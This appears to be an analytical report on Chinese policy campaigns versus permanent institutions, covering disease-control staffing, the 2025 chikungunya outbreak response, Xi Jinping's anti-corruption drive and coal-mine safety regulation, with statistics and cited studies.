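These numbers fell even though the government had adopted a rule to prevent understaffing. *Trends and inequality of human resource in centers for disease control* reports that the rule, adopted in 2014, set a standard of 1.75 staff per 10,000 residents, rising to 3 in sparsely populated areas. For a population of 1.41 billion, this means at least 247,000 staff. In 2019, just before the pandemic, China was almost 60,000 short, and the number of staff had fallen every year since 2016.

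A lack of money caused much of the decline. Local governments fund the local CDCs, and before 2020 they did not prioritise disease control. CDC staff had modest salaries and were not allowed to earn extra income. The year before the pandemic, the centre in the city of Jinan could fill only two of five vacancies. *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* also blames a 2012 reform that turned the CDCs into non-profit public institutes and led to cuts in jobs and pay. Only 20 per cent of provincial CDCs had the minimum set of top-grade equipment.

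The post-SARS campaign left buildings, a law, a staffing standard and a good reporting system, but the skilled workforce needed to run them slowly shrank. This happened without anyone having to decide to dismantle anything, because county leaders gained little by hiring an epidemiologist in a year with no epidemic and evidently faced little penalty for ignoring the 2014 standard.

### Zero-COVID and its stand-down

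Zero-COVID, the policy of stopping every outbreak, was the largest health mobilization since Mao. It required mass testing, contact tracing, quarantine and phone-based health codes, and CDC staff could do only part of this. The Diplomat reported while the policy was in force that neighbourhood residents' committees and subdistrict offices, the lowest tiers of urban government, did much of the work, along with party members and volunteers. The policy kept infections low for most of three years, at a very high cost to local governments. Officials could show loyalty by exceeding their orders, and some residents' committees reportedly kept people locked down longer than the official guidelines allowed.

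When the government abandoned the policy in December 2022, the work of testing, tracing and confining people ended almost at once, and so did the special payments for it. CDC leaders in Beijing told Wang and colleagues that some centres had ended the contracts of temporary staff and moved others into different jobs, such as public health posts in rural areas. Other centres had run out of office space for the people they had hired. The share of health professionals had stayed at about three-quarters, so a good part of the growth had gone into administration.

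However, the permanent workforce did not collapse. Wang and colleagues report 16.9 CDC staff per 100,000 people in 2023, which works out at about 238,000, almost as many as the year before. (Their article prints the ratio as "per thousand", which would mean 24 million staff.) One Beijing centre grew from about 280 posts in 2019 to around 500 in 2024. Wang and colleagues still expect people to leave for hospitals and private companies as the economy improves, because the government has not raised basic salaries. The early signs are better than after SARS, but the shortage after SARS took more than a decade to become severe.

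The government also created the National Disease Control and Prevention Administration in 2021, while zero-COVID was still in force. Unlike the CDCs, which are technical bodies that cannot give orders to the CDCs below them, the new administration is a government department with regulatory powers. A revised infectious-disease law took effect in September 2025, and a separate law on public health emergencies followed in November. These changes should last longer than the bonuses for pandemic workers. Whether they prevent another slow decline depends largely on the local governments that pay the staff, as it did after 2014.

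### Foshan goes to war on mosquitoes

Local governments faced a new epidemic before either law was in force. On 8 July 2025, doctors in Foshan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong province, identified a case of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne viral disease that causes fever and severe joint pain. By 15 July the city had 478 confirmed cases.

Foshan set up a joint command across departments to fight its 2025 chikungunya outbreak, rather than leaving the response to its CDC and hospitals. It also activated the Patriotic Health Campaign, declared an emergency on 29 July and two days later began a one-week "special action" to kill adult mosquitoes. Nama, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The outbreak, response, and reflections on the chikungunya fever epidemic*, say the city quickly adapted the chain of command it had used for COVID-19. The city added 35 hospitals to the testing network, designated 53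 for treatment and prepared more than 3,600 isolation beds behind mosquito-proof screens, according to *Practices and insights from chikungunya prevention and Control in Guangdong, China, 2025*.

The coercion was also familiar. Soldiers sprayed streets and parks, community workers went door to door looking for standing water, and patients reportedly had to isolate in hospital (Michigan Public, 2025). PBS's *China tackles chikungunya virus outbreak with wide range of measures* reported that residents who failed to empty flowerpots and bottles could be fined up to 10,000 yuan and could have their electricity cut off. China Digital Times, a site that archives and translates Chinese online writing, collected complaints from around the province. A mother in Zhanjiang said that village committee workers had taken blood from her two children while she was on a night shift. A Foshan resident accused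 neighbourhood workers of breaking into a home to check for water and changing the lock.

Daily cases in Foshan peaked at 536 on 21 July and fell steadily after 29 July. The city ended the emergency on 26 August, after nine consecutive days with fewer than 50 new cases, according to China Daily's *Foshan ends emergency response to Chikungunya outbreak as cases drop* (2025). The special action came ten days after the peak, so it cannot explain why cases stopped rising, though it probably helped to end the epidemic. District officials had already mobilized residents for a clean-up on the weekend of 19–20 July, and hospitals had been finding cases for nearly two weeks.

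Routine work had improved too. When chikungunya struck the nearby city of Dongguan in 2010, the CDC found out 30 days after the first suspected case. In Foshan it found out after 11 days, because a primary-care doctor noticed several patients with similar symptoms and reported them. The authorities then waited another week before issuing a public warning.

### The second wave

Foshan's success did not extend to Jiangmen, about 35 kilometres away. *The 2025 Chikungunya Outbreak in Guangdong Province, China* (Remis, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tropical storms hit Guangdong in September and left pools of water where mosquitoes could breed. Jiangmen went from 26 new cases in one week to 2,238 in the next. It declared its own emergency on 19 September, launched another Patriotic Health Campaign and ended the emergency on 24 October. Its total was 10,035 cases, compared with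 8,948 in Foshan. (*Epidemic features and potential impact of vaccine campaigns* counts 9,703 cases in Foshan for July and August alone.) By early October the disease had reached all 21 cities in the province.

The storms created new breeding sites and Jiangmen had seen few cases before, so this was not quite a rebound. It still illustrates how little protection a mosquito campaign provides once it ends. The effect of spraying wears off quickly because it kills the adult mosquitoes but leaves the larvae, which can become adults within a week. Lin Lifeng, chief scientist at Guangdong's CDC, told Ma Xiaohua (2026), in *登革热病例同比激增近9成，专家谈今夏“两热”防控关键*, that mosquito numbers can recover quickly from the day after spraying if the standing water remains.

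Lin wants residents to empty containers every week, so that the clean-up is no longer a short-term campaign. He points to Hong Kong, where inspectors can enter homes and people are legally responsible for standing water. Officials there told him they rarely need to punish anyone. Hong Kong recorded only nine locally acquired cases of chikungunya in 2025, while Guangdong had nearly 26,000, a huge gap even allowing for Guangdong's much larger population. Some of the gap must be luck, because the virus took hold in Foshan first and Hong Kong had time to prepare.

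### Back to the mosquitoes in 2026

The national government made part of the response permanent. From 1 April 2026, it classified chikungunya as a Class B infectious disease, the same legal category as dengue. It also issued a joint control plan for the two diseases and promised to "normalize" the Patriotic Health Campaign, the official term for making it routine, as Beijing News (2026) reported. By June, public places in Foshan's Nanhai district had more than 38,600 mosquito-killing lamps, as well as automatic monitors that track mosquito numbers, according to Xinhua.

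Equipment still needs maintenance. Chen Xiaoguang, a mosquito researcher who has worked on outbreaks in Guangzhou and Foshan, told Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) that some places had installed gates in their drains to keep mosquitoes out and then neglected them. Within months some had broken and others had filled with rubbish. Chen thought the Patriotic Health Campaign was a useful way to get neighbours to act together, since mosquitoes fly back into a clean park from the housing estate beside it. But Chen said the campaign was hard to keep going in normal times.

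Guangdong was mobilizing again by the summer. In August, Guangzhou sent more than 300 militia members to help control mosquitoes, according to 中新网's *广州300余名民兵奔赴蚊媒防控一线* (2026). In September the affected area was still growing, and health officials in Huizhou expected cases to rise quickly, as Li Xiaohui (2026) reported in *惠州9月传染病风险提示，登革热、基孔肯雅热为高风险类别*. On 21 September Zhongshan's party secretary, Guo Wenhai, held a video conference with every township and village in the city. He called for "whole-city mobilization" and told officials to prepare for a big battle in order to prevent one, according to the city's news site.

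Huizhou was by then combining emergency orders with ordinary regulation. It required clinics to test every patient with a fever, a rule familiar from the pandemic. On 28 September a small private clinic diagnosed a feverish patient with a respiratory infection and did not register or report the case. The patient tested positive for chikungunya at a hospital the next day. The district health bureau fined the clinic 2,000 yuan and, Li Xiaohui reported, published the case as a warning.

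## Has the anti-corruption drive stopped being a campaign?

The anti-corruption drive that Xi Jinping began in late 2012 is the clearest exception to the usual pattern, in which a campaign surges and then winds down. The party disciplined 182,000 people in 2013 and 983,000 in 2025, and it has never set an end date. A permanent agency now runs the drive with its own staff, laws and inspection teams. In those respects the drive has stopped being a campaign. But the agency still launches shorter campaigns, and one of them probably accounts for much of the recent rise.

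### Peaks and lulls before Xi

Earlier anti-corruption drives faded. In January 1982, the leadership ordered a crackdown on smuggling and other economic crimes that had spread with the market reforms. The 1989 Tiananmen protests were partly about official corruption. That August, two months after the army crushed them, courts and prosecutors offered leniency to corrupt officials who confessed by the end of October.

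Another drive began in August 1993. According to Zeng's *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China’s Anticorruption Enforcement*, the party's discipline inspectors in Jilin province received 48,921 complaints that year, more than half of them in the last four months. They opened 5,340 cases over the year, but only 38 per cent of them in those four months, barely more than the third expected at an even pace. The public evidently responded to the drive faster than the inspectors did. When a drive in 1995 wound down, Jiang Zemin, then party leader, spoke of fitting the struggle against corruption around economic construction, reform and stability.

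Zeng's national figures, which start in 1998, peak in 1998–2001, after a huge smuggling scandal in Fujian province, and again in 2007–2010 and 2013. Besides responding to scandals, the centre used anti-corruption drives to make provinces obey when the economy was overheating, and party leaders used them to replace opponents with supporters.

Zeng also tested whether provinces were responding to the centre's calls or to routine personnel management. Zeng measured personnel management by the share of outsiders in each province's top party committee, because the party rotates officials between provinces partly to keep them out of local corruption networks. Zeng measured the centre's emphasis by the word count of the communiqué that the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI), the party's anti-corruption body, issues after its meeting at the start of each year. The outcome was the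 number of officials of county rank or above whom the party disciplined, per 10,000 public employees.

The share of outsiders made no detectable difference. But in years with the longest communiqué, provinces disciplined 0.39 more officials per 10,000 than in years with one of average length, an increase of roughly 9 per cent on the usual rate of about 4.5. The increase was 1.18 per 10,000 in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing, the four cities that the central government controls directly.

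These results fit the idea that enforcement followed the centre's attention, though a word count is a crude measure of political will. The 2013 communiqué was shorter than average, but punishments rose sharply that year. Local officials must have had better ways to tell that Xi was serious.

### A drive acquires institutions

The CCDI's main tool has been the inspection tour. A central team spends about two months in a province, ministry or state company, collecting complaints and examining how it is run. Carothers (2021), in *Xi's Anti-Corruption Campaign*, counts 297 such inspections in Xi's first five-year term, 3.6 times as many as in the previous five years. The leadership doesn't announce the targets in advance, and teams return to some places to check that nobody has relaxed. Inspections reportedly produced leads for more than half of the investigations into leading cadres. By January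 2016 the CCDI also had permanent teams inside all 139 central party and state institutions.

In March 2018, the government created the National Supervisory Commission. It took over anti-corruption work from several state bodies, including the prosecutors' office, and absorbed about a fifth of the prosecutors' staff nationwide. The commission and the CCDI share an office and work as one organization under two names. The CCDI alone could punish only party members, but together they can also punish state employees and village officials who never joined the party. A new law also let prosecutors use the investigators' findings as evidence in court, and it let investigators hold people in a form of custody called *liuzhi*, which is outside the ordinary criminal process.

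The party also rewrote its discipline code three times. Pei (2025), in *From Purge to Control*, counts the articles in each version:

| Section of the code | 2003 | 2015 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political discipline | 15 | 18 | 26 | 28 |
| Organizational discipline | 12 | 17 | 15 | 17 |
| Integrity and other violations | 103 | 50 | 54 | 61 |

The 2015 version of the party's disciplinary rules made it an offence to criticize major party policies "recklessly", to form cliques or to resist an investigation. The 2018 version added disloyalty, obstructing inspectors and carrying out central policies half-heartedly. Since 2023, the party has also been able to punish members for privately reading banned publications or seeking political patrons.

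### Counting the people

Every year the CCDI publishes the number of people it disciplines. The totals below come from its releases. Pei collects the figures up to 2023, and *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed* (Cao, 2026) reports those for 2024 and 2025.

| Year | People disciplined | Of provincial or ministerial rank and above |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 182,000 | 31 |
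| 2014 | 232,000 | 68 |
| 2015 | 336,000 | 90 |
| 2016 | 415,000 | 76 |
| 2017 | 527,000 | 58 |
| 2018 | 621,000 | 51 |
| 2019 | 587,000 | 41 |
| 2020 | 604,000 | 27 |
| 2021 | 627,000 | 36 |
| 2022 | 592,000 | 53 |
| 2023 | 610,000 | 49 |
| 2024 | 889,000 | 73 |
| 2025 | 983,000 | 69 |
| January–September 2026 | 680,000 | 105 |

The early figures for senior officials may include some who were only under investigation. The annual totals add up to just over 7.2 million by the end of 2025, which matches the running total in Chinascope's *China Reports Record 1 Million Corruption Cases in 2025* (2026).

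The pressure has not been constant. The number of people disciplined each year rose until 2018, stayed near 600,000 for five years and then jumped. Senior officials had something like a lull, as punishments at their level fell by more than two-thirds between 2015 and 2020 before climbing again. The CCDI's *中央纪委国家监委通报2026年1至9月全国纪检监察机关监督检查审查调查情况* (2026) reports almost the same number of people disciplined in the first nine months of 2026 as the 677,000 that 宋's *今年前九个月 全国纪检监察机关共接收信访举报314.4万件次* (2025) reports for the same months of 2025. But the number of senior officials among them rose from 41 to 105.

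Scholars have interpreted the 2024 figure differently. Pei took 889,000 as the total for the first nine months and projected 1.185 million for the year, nearly double the 2023 total. The official release gives 889,000 for the whole year, an increase of 46 per cent. *Xi Jinping’s Corruption Quagmire* (Wedeman 2025) includes a full-year table by rank that adds up to about the same number.

In Pei's table, officials' share of the people disciplined fell from 32 per cent in 2023 to 22 per cent in 2024, which Pei thought might be because Xi's allies were protecting them. Wedeman's figures put the 2024 share at 31 per cent, so there was probably no sudden drop. The share was also 31 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. Most of the others disciplined were ordinary party members in villages, companies and elsewhere.

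Being disciplined is also very different from going to prison, as the figures for 2025 show:

| 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases opened | 1.012 million |
| People disciplined | 983,000 |
| People held in *liuzhi* custody | 47,000 |
| People prosecuted for duty-related crimes, such as bribery | 29,000 |

The first three figures come from the CCDI's annual work report, which its head, Li Xi, delivered in January 2026. The number of prosecutions comes from Xinhua's *China steps up judicial efforts to fight corruption* (2026). Most people who are disciplined receive a warning or another light penalty, and many have not taken a bribe. About 262,000 people received penalties in 2025 under Xi Jinping's eight-point rules, which cover banquets, gifts and bureaucratic conduct, according to Huanqiu's *2025年全国查处违反中央八项规定精神问题二十九万余起* (2026). That number equals more than a quarter of the year's total.

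Counts of senior officials need similar care because they differ by source. For 2025, Xinhua's *China maintains strong momentum in anti-corruption drive* (2026) reports investigations of 65 officials whom the central party manages directly, while Li Xi's report gives 181. Cao reports 115 of provincial or ministerial rank or above. The smallest figure probably covers only cases the CCDI announced publicly, and the largest probably includes centrally managed officials of lower rank.

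### A campaign inside the permanent agency

Much of the rise since 2023 probably comes from a three-year drive, due to finish in 2026, against misconduct that directly affects ordinary people. Its scope includes school meals, village assets, medical insurance funds and care for the elderly. In 2025, the authorities punished 627,000 people under it, equal to 64 per cent of everyone disciplined that year. Li Xi described its method as a "general war" on a broad front combined with "assaults" on selected problems.

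This drive has a deadline, special targets and concentrated pressure from above, so it looks much more like a campaign than the wider effort does. A commentator quoted in Radio Free Asia's *中共前三季处分105名省部级及以上官员* (2026) called the punishments of 2026 a large-scale movement inside the party, using the old word *yundong*.

The CCDI plans to draw up guidance for continuing the grassroots drive as routine work. It says the drive produced 32 national rules and similar documents in 2025, on subjects such as school catering and funeral services. If punishments fall back towards 600,000 in 2027, that would suggest the record totals of 2024 and 2025 were largely a temporary surge on top of a permanent programme.

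### Has it deterred anyone?

An official thinking about taking a bribe has to guess how long enforcement will last. If it will fade within a year, the official can wait and take bribes later. Political scientists call a threat credible when its targets expect the government to follow through. Melanie Manion, whose earlier work described how anti-corruption campaigns disrupted formal rules, regarded Xi's drive as a more credible commitment because it came with changes to the discipline agencies.

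Carothers largely agrees, and points to signs that behaviour changed. Sales of luxury goods fell, companies spent less on entertainment and travel, and officials got smaller discounts when they bought apartments. The party also kept enforcing its early rules. The CCDI has published the number of eight-point violations every month since 2013, and the December 2025 figures were the 148th set in a row. But Carothers doubts that the party can achieve clean government without independent courts and media, and notes that the drive has spared Xi's allies.

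Wedeman sees the drive as a war of attrition that has bogged down. In Wedeman's model, officials repeatedly choose whether to be corrupt, and each corrupt act brings a reward and some risk of being caught. A crackdown should raise that risk enough to make corrupt officials stop and keep honest ones from starting. Wedeman tested this against a database of officials whose cases gave the dates their corruption began and ended.

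Among 3,004 accused officials of middle and senior rank, three-quarters had turned corrupt before 2013 and carried on after the crackdown began. Among 15,866 low-ranking officials, more than half of those charged in recent years had turned corrupt during it. Offenders also seemed to be getting away with it for longer:

| Rank | Average years corrupt before capture, all cases | Cases in 2013 | Cases in 2023 |
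|---|---|---|---|
| Township and below | 5.6 | 5.2 | 9.3 |
| County | 11.3 | 8.2 | 14.1 |
| City | 14.2 | 10.3 | 20.0 |
| Province or ministry | 17.0 | 10.1 | 22.7 |

Wedeman infers that the risk of capture has fallen, but a sample of caught officials cannot show how many others the drive deterred. Delays before capture could lengthen whether the drive was succeeding or failing. If it had deterred every official from turning corrupt after 2012, everyone caught in 2023 would have been corrupt for more than ten years, and the average delay would keep rising as investigators worked through the old cases.

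Investigators' priorities also affect the sample. In his plan for 2026, Li Xi tells them to concentrate on officials who have neither curbed nor stopped their corruption. An official who stopped taking bribes in 2013 is therefore less likely to appear in the database than one who kept taking them.

The figures for low-ranking officials prove that many people took their first bribe during the crackdown, but they don't show whether this happened less often than before. These officials were caught an average of five and a half years after they started, so most of those caught in the 2020s would have started after 2012 even if the number of new offenders had halved.

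Wedeman also found that of 210 officials who rose to senior rank after 2013 and later faced corruption charges, 134 were already corrupt when they were promoted. This finding is more damaging to the party because it points to a failure of selection rather than deterrence. The party chose these people while its inspectors were supposed to be screening candidates.

Wedeman also estimates how far corruption has weakened the chain of command. Orders pass through five levels, from the province to the village. If 3 per cent of officials at each level are corrupt, the chance that everyone in a given chain is clean is 0.97 to the fifth power, or about 86 per cent. But if that 3 per cent counts only the offenders who were caught, and the authorities catch one in five, the true share of corrupt officials is 15 per cent and the chance of a clean chain falls to 44 per cent. If they catch one in ten,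 the share is 30 per cent and the chance is 17 per cent.

However, the starting figure of 3 per cent is doubtful. It appears to come from dividing the 197,000 officials punished in an average year by the 7 million who work for state agencies. Wedeman puts the total number of public functionaries at about 40 million, and dividing by that number instead raises the estimate from 44 per cent to 88 per cent. The model also assumes that corruption at one level is unrelated to corruption at the next, although corrupt superiors often protect corrupt subordinates.

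Wedeman has good evidence that the drive failed to stop many officials from being corrupt. There is much less evidence on whether corruption as a whole has gone up or down, but Carothers's indirect economic evidence suggests that at least some kinds declined.

### From removing rivals to controlling officials

Pei thinks the drive's purpose has changed. In Xi's first term it removed powerful opponents, including Zhou Yongkang, a former member of the Politburo Standing Committee. By the 2020s most known rivals were gone, and many of the officials who fell had been promoted under Xi. Pei argues that the leadership now uses discipline mainly to enforce obedience, and that the longer political section of the code made this possible.

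The timing provides mixed support. Punishments rose after the 2015 revision, but they had already risen by 85 per cent between 2013 and 2015. They fell slightly after the 2018 revision. The large increase after the 2023 revision coincided with the grassroots drive, which explains it at least as well as the revision does. The shorter section on integrity does not mean that the party cared less about bribery, because the 2015 revision removed many provisions that duplicated the criminal law.

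Pei also examined the charges against 118 senior and 112 mid-level officials whose cases concluded between 2023 and early 2025. Resisting investigation was the most common of the newer offences, charged in 30 per cent of the senior cases and 77 per cent of the mid-level ones. Few officials were charged with explicitly political behaviour. Four senior officials were charged with reading or possessing banned publications, for example, and two with recklessly criticizing the centre. Leaving aside resisting investigation and withholding information from the party, Pei estimates that the new political and organizational offences figured in about 10 per cent of the senior cases and perhaps 25 per cent of the mid-level ones.

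The charge of resisting an investigation cannot explain why the party chose its target, because an official can resist only after the investigation has begun. The charge gives investigators leverage over people they already suspect. The samples also include only the most severe cases, and Pei suspects that the party punishes many lower-ranking members for political offences without publishing the details.

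The inspection tours are better evidence for the control reading. Carothers classified 459 reforms that 30 institutions, mostly provincial governments, reported after a round of inspections in 2018. Just under 30 per cent dealt directly with corruption. The rest were about management, loyalty and carrying out central policy. After its inspection, Fujian province organized more than 10,000 small groups of cadres to study political slogans. The state assets commission, which oversees the largest state companies, said it had cut its outgoing paperwork by 45 per cent.

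This suggests that control was part of the drive well before 2023, alongside the pursuit of bribery. Purges have also continued. Wedeman describes what looks like a second purge of the armed forces in 2023 and 2024, and two former defence ministers are among those purged.

### Are officials afraid to act?

Many observers believe that the drive has made cadres passive. Cadres who approve a land sale or meet a business owner can attract investigators, while those who do nothing usually don't. Carothers reports that inspectors often criticized "not working", the official phrase for cadres who delay decisions or avoid initiative, and that some of this passivity occurred in every major anti-corruption campaign in the party's history.

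Xi has acknowledged the problem. In 2016 he proposed that the party not punish officials for mistakes caused by inexperience or a lack of clear rules, or for unintended errors made while promoting development. The Central Committee wrote this promise into a major resolution in July 2024, but Xi left it out of a speech to the CCDI six months later. Pei takes this as a sign that Xi wavers between reassuring officials and threatening them.

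The party also punishes inaction. In 2025 it dealt with 119,418 cases in which officials had shirked responsibility, failed to act, acted recklessly or only pretended to act. This figure is not a measure of passivity, because it also counts reckless action and depends on how hard inspectors look. Li Xi's report also mentions Sanhe, a city in Hebei, where the authorities punished officials for making blind decisions and carrying out orders mechanically. A cautious official therefore cannot be sure of avoiding punishment either by following orders or by delaying.

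Economic evidence is hard to interpret too. Local governments sold less land after inspections, which Carothers takes as a sign of less corruption, but the decline could also mean that honest officials had become afraid to approve sales. Such fear is consistent with Wedeman's finding that bribery continued, since an official can refuse to take responsibility for a risky project and still take a bribe from an old friend. Some chilling effect seems very likely, but its size is unclear.

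### Why the drive did not wind down

A permanent agency helped keep the drive going, since it has staff to pay, cases to finish and inspections to repeat. In 2025, 99,000 discipline officials took part in practical training. But China also had full-time discipline inspectors and anti-corruption prosecutors in the 1990s and 2000s, and enforcement still rose and fell with the central leadership's attention. Xi's reforms made the agency larger and harder for local leaders to obstruct, but the earlier record suggests that an agency alone would not have sustained enforcement.

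Xi's own stake probably mattered more. The drive removed opponents early on, and it still lets him discipline officials he promoted himself. He has also tied his reputation to it. He declared an "overwhelming victory" in 2018 and again in 2022, but continued the drive both times. In October 2026 he told the Central Committee that discipline had to become stricter among officials at all levels, according to *В Китае с начала года возбуждено 73 дела о коррупции в отношении* (Филипповский, 2026).

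The leadership has also used the drive to pursue many of its other priorities. In the first eleven months of 2019, the party disciplined more than 99,000 people for corruption connected with poverty relief. Inspectors pursued officials who protected gangs, and in 2020 they reported punishing 1,112 cadres in Beijing for failures in the Covid-19 response. The CCDI's tasks for 2026 include checking how local governments reduce hidden debt, protect the environment and prevent a return to poverty. When the leadership's priorities change, the inspectors get new work, whereas an agency with only one task would lose attention.

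Each of these supports partly depends on the others, and Xi has been in charge for all fourteen years. A successor would inherit the commission, the code and the inspection teams, but might have much less reason to use them as forcefully as Xi has.

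## Can campaigns prevent industrial disasters?

Coal mining was once by far the most dangerous large industry in China. Around 2000, miners made up less than 4 per cent of the industrial workforce but over 45 per cent of industrial deaths, according to Shi and Xi's *Race to Safety*. A gas explosion that kills a hundred people embarrasses the leadership. Between explosions, though, safety mostly costs money, because a mine that stops work whenever gas builds up sells less coal and pays less tax. The government has tried both campaigns and permanent regulation in this industry, and has recorded the number of deaths every year.

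### From 7,000 deaths a year to about 200

| Year | Coal-mine deaths | Deaths per million tonnes of coal |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 7,619 a year on average | |
| 2002 | About 7,000 | About 4.8 |
| 2014 | 931 | 0.24 |
| 2025 | About 217 | 0.045 |

The late-1990s average comes from Eco-Business' *China cites rise in coal deaths despite drive to cut output*, and the 2002 toll comes from Green's *China claims coal mine deaths down to record low*. The Economist's *Mining safety* (2015) gives the 2014 figures and reports a twenty-fold improvement in the death rate since 2002. For 2025, the National Bureau of Statistics of China published only the death rate. Multiplying it by the year's output, 4.83 billion tonnes according to *China’s coal output hits record in 2025 even as it burns less*, gives about 217 deaths. Deaths therefore fell by about 97 per cent between 2002 and 2025, while output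 more than tripled.

### Death ceilings and false reports

Part of the fall could be false reporting, because officials had a strong reason to report fewer deaths. In 2004 the central government began giving each province annual limits on accident deaths, which researchers call "death ceilings", with separate limits for different kinds of accident. Exceeding a ceiling could prevent officials from being promoted, so a vague duty to keep workers safe became a number that superiors could check, like economic growth.

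In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang tested for manipulation by comparing the deaths that provinces reported with their ceilings in each category of accident. Nobody can control accidents precisely, so if a province's ceiling is 100, honest totals of 101 to 105 should be about as common as totals of 96 to 100. But Fisman and Wang found far fewer totals just above the ceiling than just below it. Some provinces had evidently lowered their totals to meet the ceiling, perhaps by leaving out a death or recording it under another heading.

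A province close to its limit could also have halted dangerous work in December, and the lives saved would produce some of the same pattern. Fisman and Wang found larger declines in deaths where provinces had also given city officials safety incentives, so the ceilings may have both improved safety and led to false reports.

Small accidents are the easiest to hide. In October 2026 a court in Shanxi, China's main coal province, jailed 41 people over 48 fatal mining accidents that killed 54 people between 2006 and 2022, according to Xinhua's *41 sentenced to jail for major mining accidents in north China* (2026). Nearly all of these accidents must have killed just one person. The convictions included bribery and failing to report accidents, and some contractors had delayed rescues by staying silent. The death ceilings predated all these accidents, so the extra pressure on officials did not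 guarantee that mines would report accidents honestly.

Even so, hidden deaths are very unlikely to explain most of the decline. Tim Wright, who has studied the industry for decades, concludes in *The Political Economy of China's Dramatically Improved Coal Safety Record* (2021) that the figures almost certainly reflect a remarkable improvement. The official count also includes many deaths that got little publicity. SX Coal's *Summary of China's main coal mine ancients in 2025* (2026), an unofficial tally, lists 15 accidents with 38 deaths, less than a fifth of the number the official rate implies. If officials admitted only the deaths that journalists had already found, the two totals would be much closer.

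### Why the mines became safer

At first, attention from top leaders did not reduce mining deaths. In 2003 Wen Jiabao, who was about to become premier, went down a mine to eat dumplings with the miners and told local officials that safety was the party's priority. Over the next three years, more than 18,000 miners died, as many as in the previous three. Safety improved most sharply later, after the government had changed both the industry and its supervision.

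China closed thousands of small coal mines. In 2003 township and village mines produced 35 per cent of the country's coal. Local governments owned most of them and also supervised them, so a county that closed an unsafe pit lost revenue. By early 2019, according to a regulator's notice that Wright cites, the average mine could produce 920,000 tonnes a year, and large mines supplied 80 per cent of output. Closing a mine ends the danger to its miners unless somebody reopens it, so this gain needs less daily vigilance than, say, keeping a pollution scrubber switched on.

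Closures have dangers of their own, however. During a drive to cut output in 2016, coal prices rose and some mines due to close kept producing. Five major accidents killed 64 workers in the first half of that year, up from one accident and 21 deaths a year earlier. The head of the safety regulator named the delayed closures as one of the risks.

In 2009, Shanxi forced private mines to merge into bigger companies, partly for safety and partly to stop officials taking illicit profits from the mines. China Labour Bulletin, a workers' rights group in Hong Kong, accepted that the province was sincere but doubted that nationalization alone could solve the problem, because officials and mine companies often colluded.

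Bigger mines can also afford machines, which reduce deaths per tonne partly because fewer people work underground. If a mine that needs 1,000 workers to produce a million tonnes mechanizes and needs only 200, deaths per million tonnes fall by four-fifths even if each remaining worker faces the same danger. Wright also credits China's economic development and changes in the labour market. Miners who can find factory jobs are less willing to work in dangerous pits, and higher wages make machines a better investment.

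The government also strengthened the regulator. After China abolished its coal ministry for the second time in 1998, nobody in Beijing had much power over mine safety for a while. The government set up a dedicated coal-safety agency around the turn of the century, and in 2005 it raised the agency's parent, which oversaw all workplace safety, to ministerial rank. The inspectors answered to their own agency, which made it harder for a mine to escape punishment by befriending the county government. New rules in 2002 and 2005 also set penalties for officials who neglected safety. In 2008, Shanxi's governor had to step down after a disaster killed 277 people.

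Crackdowns after accidents can stop production within days, but they don't explain a two-decade decline well. Some of the improvement does follow the political calendar. In a 2013 study cited by Shi and Xi, Nie, Jiang and Wang found that provincial death rates fell before the annual political meetings called the "two sessions". Officials probably wanted to avoid a disaster at a sensitive time, much as they wanted blue skies for foreign visitors.

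Wright concludes that economic changes mattered a great deal, but that state policy was central at least to the speed and size of the improvement. Shi and Xi's figures support this, because coal-mine deaths fell faster in the 2000s than other workplace deaths, and general prosperity should have helped workers in other industries too. Dividing the credit between closures, machines and inspectors is harder, since the government promoted all three in the same years.

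### When officials side with the mine

A mine owner who wants to take risks needs local officials to ignore them. In July 2001, flooding killed 81 miners in Nandan county, Guangxi, and local officials helped the owner hide the disaster. The county's head had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years.

Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, studied how common such arrangements were by using a change in who controlled the 94 big state mines. The mines belonged to the central government until 1998, when it handed both management and safety supervision to the provinces. It took safety supervision back in 2001. Jia and Nie compared death rates in 22 provinces between 1995 and 2005 and found that they were higher in the years of provincial control, by about half the overall average of 2.5 deaths per million tonnes.

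That comparison could reflect anything else that happened between 1998 and 2000. The state mines had been losing money, for instance, and may have spent less on safety. So Jia and Nie also looked at whether the vice-governor responsible for safety in each province was born there. They reasoned that a native would have more local connections and could strike corrupt deals more easily. Under provincial control, death rates were about twice as high where the vice-governor was a native. Before 1998 and after 2001, the vice-governor's birthplace made no detectable difference.

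This is much better evidence of collusion, since low profits alone would not explain why a vice-governor's birthplace mattered only in those three years. It is still indirect, because Jia and Nie did not observe any bribes. The published version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017), keeps the main findings but describes the link between decentralization and deaths as a correlation.

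The model also shows why rare accidents are hard to deter. An official who lets a mine use a dangerous method gains a bribe and extra revenue, but risks losing a career worth *R*. The expected loss is *p* × *m* × *R*, where *p* is the chance of an accident and *m* is the chance that superiors find out about it. If *p* is 10 per cent and *m* is 50 per cent, the expected loss is 5 per cent of *R*. If *p* is one in a thousand, the expected loss is only 0.1 per cent of *R*, even if superiors are certain to find out. Harsher punishment raises *R*, but it also gives officials more reason to hide an accident.

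Connections protect companies in other industries as well. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) found higher worker death rates at Chinese firms with a former senior official among their top executives. These firms had few safety inspections, if any. After a fatal accident, their share prices fell and the well-connected executives tended to leave, so the connections seem to have helped firms avoid safety rules more than they protected anyone after an accident.

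### Keeping up with the neighbours

Superiors can make local leaders care about safety by comparing them with one another. In 2010 Sichuan's officials were embarrassed that their province still had so many small mines when Shanxi had closed so many, and the provincial safety bureau set new targets for every city. One official described an "unfolding competition on workplace safety".

Shi and Xi looked for this competition in quarterly deaths from 163 coal-producing cities between 2001 and 2011. Leaders of cities in the same province compete for the same promotions, while those in other provinces have different superiors. If career rivalry affects deaths, a city's deaths should rise and fall with those of other cities in its province, even distant ones, and much less with those of nearby cities in other provinces.

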